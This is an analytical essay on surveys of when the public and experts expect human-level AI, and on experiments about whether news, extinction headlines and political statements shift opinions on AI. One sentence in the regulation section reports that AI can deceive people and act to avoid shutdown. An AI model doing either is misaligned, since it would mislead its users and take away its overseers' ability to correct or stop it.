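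The result also changes if we count only the people who gave a date. Of these, 46% expected machines to do all jobs within ten years, and the median answer was 11 to 15 years ahead, in the late 2030s. A journalist could report from the same data that Swedes expect human-level AI in the late 2030s, or that most don't expect it at all. The paper's abstract says respondents placed AGI more than 20 years away, but only about a fifth of those who expected it chose that answer.

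Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and they may have been more interested in AI than the rest. Still, a majority of everyone invited would have expected machines that do all jobs only if about 57% of the non-respondents expected them, twice the share among respondents.

Americans seem much less inclined than Swedes to say never. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 about "Expert-level AI", very few said nobody would ever develop it. But the institute described a system that performs as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, which is easier than doing every job. It also told respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on such systems. Only a survey with the same wording in both countries could show how much Swedes and Americans differ.

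### Superintelligence without human-level AI?

In the Swedish survey, 33.9% of respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence, but only 28.4% expected machines that do every job as well as people. These results seem inconsistent, because a machine smarter than everyone should be able to do their jobs. The difference of about 50 people is unlikely to be due to chance.

Respondents may have read the two questions differently. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing, nursing and hairdressing, and the wording of that question included robots. "Superintelligence" suggests a mind, which might surpass everyone at military strategy and hacking without being able to fit a pipe or comfort a patient. Someone could consistently expect superintelligence but not machines that can do every job, at least if they doubt that a superintelligence would soon design good robots, or if they think some jobs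 need a human being.

Another possibility is that some people used the superintelligence question to express a general worry about AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues statistically sorted respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. Among the optimists, 47% of the sample, only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Among the "ambivalent", 42% of the sample, 65% expected it. About 70% of this group expected mass unemployment, and about as many expected damage to democracy. The remaining 11% of the sample were sceptics who expected little from AI, good or bad. The question about jobs describes nothing obviously good or bad, so a worried person has less reason to say yes to it.

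The dates fit this explanation fairly well. More people expected human-level machines within ten years than expected uncontrollable superintelligence, which makes sense if machines must match people before surpassing them. The order reverses only because twice as many people put superintelligence more than 20 years away as said the same of human-level machines. That answer commits a respondent to very little, and some may have chosen it because they saw the danger as real but remote.

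The researchers did not publish how many people gave each combination of answers, so we cannot tell how many expected superintelligence but not human-level machines. Asking separately about office jobs and manual jobs would help show which explanation is right. For now, the result is a reason not to treat the 33.9% as a considered forecast, but only weak evidence that Swedes reason badly about AI.

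### When the public expected AI before the experts did

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. They defined it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their 2019 report, the median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When they combined the individual forecasts into one curve, it reached 50% in 2026. A similar calculation for AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2061.

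The researchers' survey used a stricter definition, which required machines to beat people at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the difference, partly because an earlier pilot survey had produced similar results with another definition. But the pilot described AI with the intelligence of an average human, which is also much less demanding than the researchers' definition, so the stricter definition could still explain the difference.

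The computer scientist Toby Walsh found the same pattern in a comparison that GovAI cites. The median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, while the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, and people who choose to read about AI may expect more from it than the public does.

The format of Zhang and Dafoe's question probably made the public's dates earlier too. People who have no idea how likely something is often say "fifty-fifty", and anyone who says this about the next ten years counts as predicting human-level AI within a decade. Many who chose "will not" in Sweden might have given a similar answer if asked for a percentage.

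*Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of surveys by the non-profit Sentience Institute, reports that in 2023 the public's median estimate was two years until AI has "general intelligence" and five years until human-level AI and superintelligence. Experts usually treat general intelligence and human-level AI as roughly the same, and superintelligence as a later stage. The institute acknowledges in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* that many of these terms have no agreed definition. Respondents may have thought that a chatbot able to talk about anything was already close to general intelligence.

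### Why the order reversed in 2026

In spring 2026, the public expected slower AI progress than AI experts and superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a panel of all three groups expected an AI model to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, as measured by METR's time horizon. The public's median was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

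The questions in the two surveys have little in common, so this reversal since 2018 doesn't necessarily mean that the public changed its mind. Zhang and Dafoe described a machine that people could picture from films, whereas the panel was asked to forecast a technical measure that few members of the public follow. In both surveys, the public's answer was roughly ten years away. People who don't know how far a technology has advanced may guess about ten years for almost any milestone. If so, the order reversed because researchers asked the panel about a much nearer milestone.

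The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. The public expected an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by then, slightly less than the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes fewer than one and a half doublings. The public's median dates imply that this would take at least ten years, even though the public expected the horizon to double within about eight months from the hour and a half at which it stood when the survey began. The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, and some may have expected progress to slow sharply. But many probably answered the two questions without comparing them.

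Experts' dates also imply a slowdown, since they allow at least three years for little more than one doubling. Even METR's slowest estimate of the doubling time, for its 50% horizon, is 196 days. While the survey was still running, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year.

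The reversal extends beyond software. Across the panel's forecasts, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of cases, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. This is good evidence that the public now expects less than experts on specific, measurable questions, but it does not show that people have become more sceptical about human-level AI since 2018. Testing that would require asking Zhang and Dafoe's question again.

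### Experts' dates depend on the definition

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the latest, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

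When researchers in the latest survey instead estimated when all *occupations* would be fully automatable, the date was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large. People may imagine a list of puzzles when they think about tasks, but a surgeon or a priest and all that the job involves when they think about occupations.

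AI researchers' answers are at least as hard to reconcile with each other as the Swedish public's. Fors Connolly and colleagues say their question about "all types of jobs" closely resembles the occupations version and may have made their respondents more sceptical.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a third definition, in which AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

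Headlines can easily omit the assumption. The experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). Interpolating between their dates gives a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, before AI Impacts began its series, and used a definition that was easier to meet (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They sent questionnaires to about 550 people, and 170 replied. The table compares these surveys with the American one from 2018.

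| Who answered | What had to arrive | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | AI that does most professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| American adults, 2018 (GovAI) | AI better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | 2026 |
| AI researchers, 2024 (Portfolio) | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
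| AI researchers, 2024 (Portfolio) | All occupations fully automatable | 2098 |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

A harder definition can come with an earlier date. AI Impacts' definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its date is eight years earlier than the panel's. This may be because the respondents differ. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at leading AI venues, while the panel also includes economists and policy researchers. Dates also differed by group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, with a median of 2040 among participants in AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited AI authors.

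Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruited from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people who choose AI research may be unusually optimistic about it, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI specifically.

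Some experts have also answered "never" when they had the option. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. By contrast, in an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and only 3.9% that nobody could achieve it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). That survey was small, and it required AGI only to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

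Even under one definition, a median doesn't show how uncertain the forecasts are. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of AI Impacts' data published by the group, recommends reporting a range instead. Combining researchers' answers to the questions about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

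### Do people who expect AI soon want more regulation?

People who expect AI soon may want the government to act if they see it as a danger. But they may also expect it soon because they are enthusiastic about it, or think it is coming too fast for regulation to help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the groups that gave the earliest dates were the most hopeful. Almost 70% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

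Surveys of the public give some support to a link between expecting advanced AI and wanting regulation. The Future of Life Institute scored Americans on how well they knew what AI can already do. 86% of high scorers expected somebody to develop Expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers, and high scorers also supported regulation more strongly. However, the score included knowing that AI can deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who believe this have a reason to want regulation no matter when they expect Expert-level AI to arrive. The comparison also covers only whether people expect such AI, not how soon.

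The Sentience Institute found that Americans expected human-level AI soon and widely supported restrictions on AI. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. But these overall results don't show that the people who expected human-level AI soonest were the ones who supported the ban.

In March 2024 Zhang and another political scientist, Anil Menon, tested the effect of a date more directly by dividing 2,440 American adults at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. The fourth read no forecast. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not increase support for limiting automation, retraining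 workers or paying everyone a basic income.

Taken together, the three forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not increase their support for these policies. Only the group given the 2060 forecast worried significantly more about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that the distant date may have seemed more credible than the nearer ones.

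If so, the experiment is weak evidence about people who actually expect AI soon. Participants' own estimates of when AI would take jobs moved only slightly, so most of those who read "2026" probably didn't believe it. The policies were also mainly about work. Someone convinced that superintelligence was two years away might care far more about whether companies could switch it off than about retraining.

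## Does media framing change what people believe about AI?

News about AI can change what people say about it immediately afterwards, but the measured effects are modest. When researchers in a large experiment questioned some participants again roughly two months later, the effects had disappeared. Headlines about extinction make people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, but researchers have found no consistent evidence that they make people care less about present harms. It is not yet known whether such headlines draw the attention of newsrooms and legislatures away from those harms.

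### Association and effect

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to read forecasts with different dates, so they could measure the forecasts' effect. Most claims about media influence rest on weaker evidence. Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that people who got more information about AI from the media supported AI more strongly. The news may have persuaded them, but this association could also arise because people who already like AI read more about it, or because a job in technology leads to both the reading and the support.

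The association between following AI news and supporting AI can be large even if the news persuades nobody. Suppose half of a population is interested in technology. Of these people, 80% follow AI news, and 60% support AI whether or not they follow the news. Of the other half, 20% follow AI news, and 30% support AI regardless of whether they follow it. Support will then be 54% among those who follow the news and 36% among those who don't.

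Survey researchers can compare people of the same age, education and occupation, but they can adjust only for what they have measured. In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns which text each person reads, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

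Influential institutions have backed Bender's objection to "end-of-humanity hype". A 2023 *Nature* editorial said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

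The strongest version of the claim is that extinction is so dramatic that it may take more than its share of newspapers' limited space and legislatures' limited time. Meanwhile, biased software may be refusing people loans today. Companies may also prefer to discuss rules for a future superintelligence because rules for their present products would cost them more.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with opening text. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines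 in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content rather than style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted *P*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

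| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
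| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of these seven changes are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. The one negative change, in the second study, just misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change in impact, so a large fall is unlikely.

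In the third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even after reading about extinction. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which is odd if they pictured the end of humanity. Some may have treated every item as a general question about how bad AI is.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

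Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction reduces people's concern about AI's present harms. Nobody in their experiment missed a story about present harms because of the extinction headlines. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, and readers may then never hear of the software. The experiment did not test for this effect.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. By contrast, the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiment to show that the distraction claim "simply is not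 true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

To test the claim about institutions, researchers would have to count articles, grants and hearings, and the answer could depend on how they count. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten stories about AI a month, six of them on present harms. After ChatGPT's release it publishes forty a month, ten on extinction and fifteen on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 60% to 38%, but the number has risen from six to fifteen. Researchers couldn't tell from either figure how many stories on present harms the newspaper would have published without the extinction stories.

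The cause is just as hard to identify. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone, but accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

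Warnings of extinction may not be the most effective way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy organisations, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. They report that concern rises more when messages focus on more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

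### A lifetime of films

Reading five headlines is a poor model of watching television and films for decades. According to *cultivation theory*, which the communication scholar George Gerbner developed from the late 1960s, people who spend years with a medium gradually come to see the world as that medium portrays it. In his best-known example, heavy viewers of television, where violence is common, tended to overestimate the danger of violence in real life. Researchers distinguish *first-order* effects, on beliefs about facts such as the crime rate, from *second-order* effects, on attitudes such as mistrust of strangers. For AI, a change in when people expect AGI would be a first-order effect, and a change in how much they dread it would be a second-order effect.

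Gerbner studied television as a whole, but later researchers found that genres can be associated with different attitudes. Young and Carpenter found that watching science fiction predicted reservations about robotics, while Brewer and colleagues linked science fiction to support for AI.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply cultivation theory to AGI in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*. They treat news and entertainment as separate influences, and distinguish what people think about AGI from what they feel about it. Their subtitle calls these cognitive and emotional pathways "diverging". If they do diverge, a survey that recorded only total hours of media use would miss the difference.

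Cultivation is hard to prove because researchers can't randomly assign people to watch science fiction for twenty years. Surveys can compare heavy and light viewers, but some people may watch films about intelligent machines because the idea already fascinates or frightens them. And if almost everyone has heard of the Terminator, researchers will struggle to find people it hasn't influenced.

### One article and one evening at Harvard

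*From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis by Obozintsev (2018), suggests how such familiar stories could weaken the effect of a single article. Obozintsev edited a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions and randomly assigned versions of it to 176 American students. The "social progress" version described better medical treatment and diet plans. The "Pandora's box" version warned that insurers might charge customers more if they showed signs of depression. A third group read both sets of passages, and a fourth read only a neutral introduction.

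Neither frame alone had a significant effect on students' emotions, their worry about AI or their opinions of it. The only significant result was an interaction, in which the two frames together produced more hope and enthusiasm than either did separately. Obozintsev suggests that readers find the benefits more believable when an article also mentions the dangers. But she ran more than thirty tests, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results at the usual threshold.

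Her experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, it would usually detect only differences of about 0.4 points or more on her five-point questions, so she could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. She also did not check that students had read the article. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) made a related check in an experiment on workplace robots, and readers rated the positive and negative articles very differently. Those ratings show that readers noticed the tone, but not that it persuaded them.

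When Obozintsev asked the students what AI made them think of, most mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Some wrote "robot apocalypse" or named Skynet, although the article was about privacy and health. Cultivation theory would predict such answers, but students could also have given them just because they remembered famous films.

Other experiments have found clearer effects on opinions about policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a study of 2,142 Americans, found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact reduced support for regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. That result complicates the argument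 about distraction, because reading about a present harm increased support for a more drastic remedy than most people who warn about AI risk propose.

Hearing an hour of argument may change people's minds more than reading headlines. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

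The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a few people moving up from the 40–60% range to the next were enough to raise the median by 20 points.

The event had no control group, so the survey cannot separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that of being asked twice or sitting in a sympathetic audience. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. About half of the 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and those who left early may have been the least impressed. Soares also co-authored the study, though Kestin put counterarguments to him during the event.

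People who said they had known little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4. Newcomers may be easier to persuade, but respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when a surprising argument might have made them feel less knowledgeable than before. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so their average is weak evidence about experts in general.

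### Politicians and loaded words

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how political messages affect opinions about AI. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician, randomly assigned to be optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

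The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing opinions. For example, the optimistic version reduced demand for intervention only among people who began as pessimists. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why parties had not made AI a central issue, since a party gains little from a message that makes voters more moderate and less active.

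Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they were probably more attentive to it than most people are to the news. Even so, a follow-up with 2,991 of them about two months later found no remaining difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up could have missed an effect of two or three points, but it would probably have detected the full 6.7 points.

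Experiments that use an invented politician cannot show what happens when Trump calls AI's danger a hoax, because voters have no loyalty to someone they have never heard of. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether a real leader endorses a position on AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the three men said different things, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message. A better test would attribute the same sentence to different people.

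No published experiment appears to have tested the words "Luddite", "doomer" or "inevitable" in arguments about AI either. Researchers could give everyone the same article by a critic and call the critic a Luddite in half of the copies. The result is hard to predict because the label can be a playful jab, an accusation or a rallying cry, according to Vallas, the sociologist interviewed by Northeastern University. The belief that the label silences critics is therefore plausible but untested.

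There is at least evidence of how legislators reason about the idea that AI is "inevitable." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, where industry witnesses often implied that nobody could prevent its development. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued on similar grounds that pausing it was unfeasible. The study attributes his conclusion to a belief in inevitability, but a transcript cannot show whether he got that belief from the witnesses or already held it. He may also have had other reasons, such as competition from China.

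### Use, jobs, data centres and distrust

Personal use is one of the few other causes that researchers have tested by experiment. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI. Those who used it became more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own jobs. This supports the idea that familiarity reduces fear, at least briefly.

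Fear for jobs is another likely cause. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66% expected AI to reduce employment, even though the researchers had shown them no statement about it. But the media may contribute to this fear. Workers know from experience when they lose a job, but they learn about employment across the country mostly from other people and the news. The statements in that experiment changed how often people mentioned job losses as a reason for government action, but not how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs.

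Data centres give some people direct experience of the AI industry, through construction noise or a higher electricity bill. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Many of the opponents probably live nowhere near one, so they must have heard about the problems from others. Researchers could compare towns where a company announces a project with similar towns where it does not, before and after the announcement. If concern about AI rose only in the first group, local experience or local news would explain the rise better than national headlines.

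*Distrust of companies* may matter more than any of these, though the evidence is again correlational. In a survey of 981 American adults, *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* found that trust predicted opinion more strongly than media use, knowledge or ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI. But people who think AI is harmful have a reason to distrust its makers, so distrust may be a result of the opinion as well as a cause.

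Opinions about regulation may depend less on general feelings about AI than on whether people think existing rules are adequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views on whether European Union regulation was appropriate were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements. It found little evidence that people simply follow partisan cues. The American evidence looks different. According to The Washington Times, Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. The change of president could explain this shift, but so could two years of news about job losses and data centres.

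### What can the timing of polls show?

The national campaign against data centres began in late 2025, so it cannot explain the jump in Americans' concern about AI between December 2022 and August 2023.

The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei received enormous coverage in the autumn of 2026, yet about as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in September as in February. This is evidence against a large and uniform media effect, but the polls could have missed an effect of the size found in experiments. Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. If a warning raised concern by the same amount among people who read it closely, and 40% of the public did, the national figure would rise by only 2.7 points. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by up to about 4.4 points by chance.

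The rise in 2023 was 14 points, far more than one article was likely to produce. Months of repeated coverage might have caused it, but so might the chatbots themselves. We cannot separate these effects using national polls alone, because no comparable group of Americans went without the coverage or without the chatbots.
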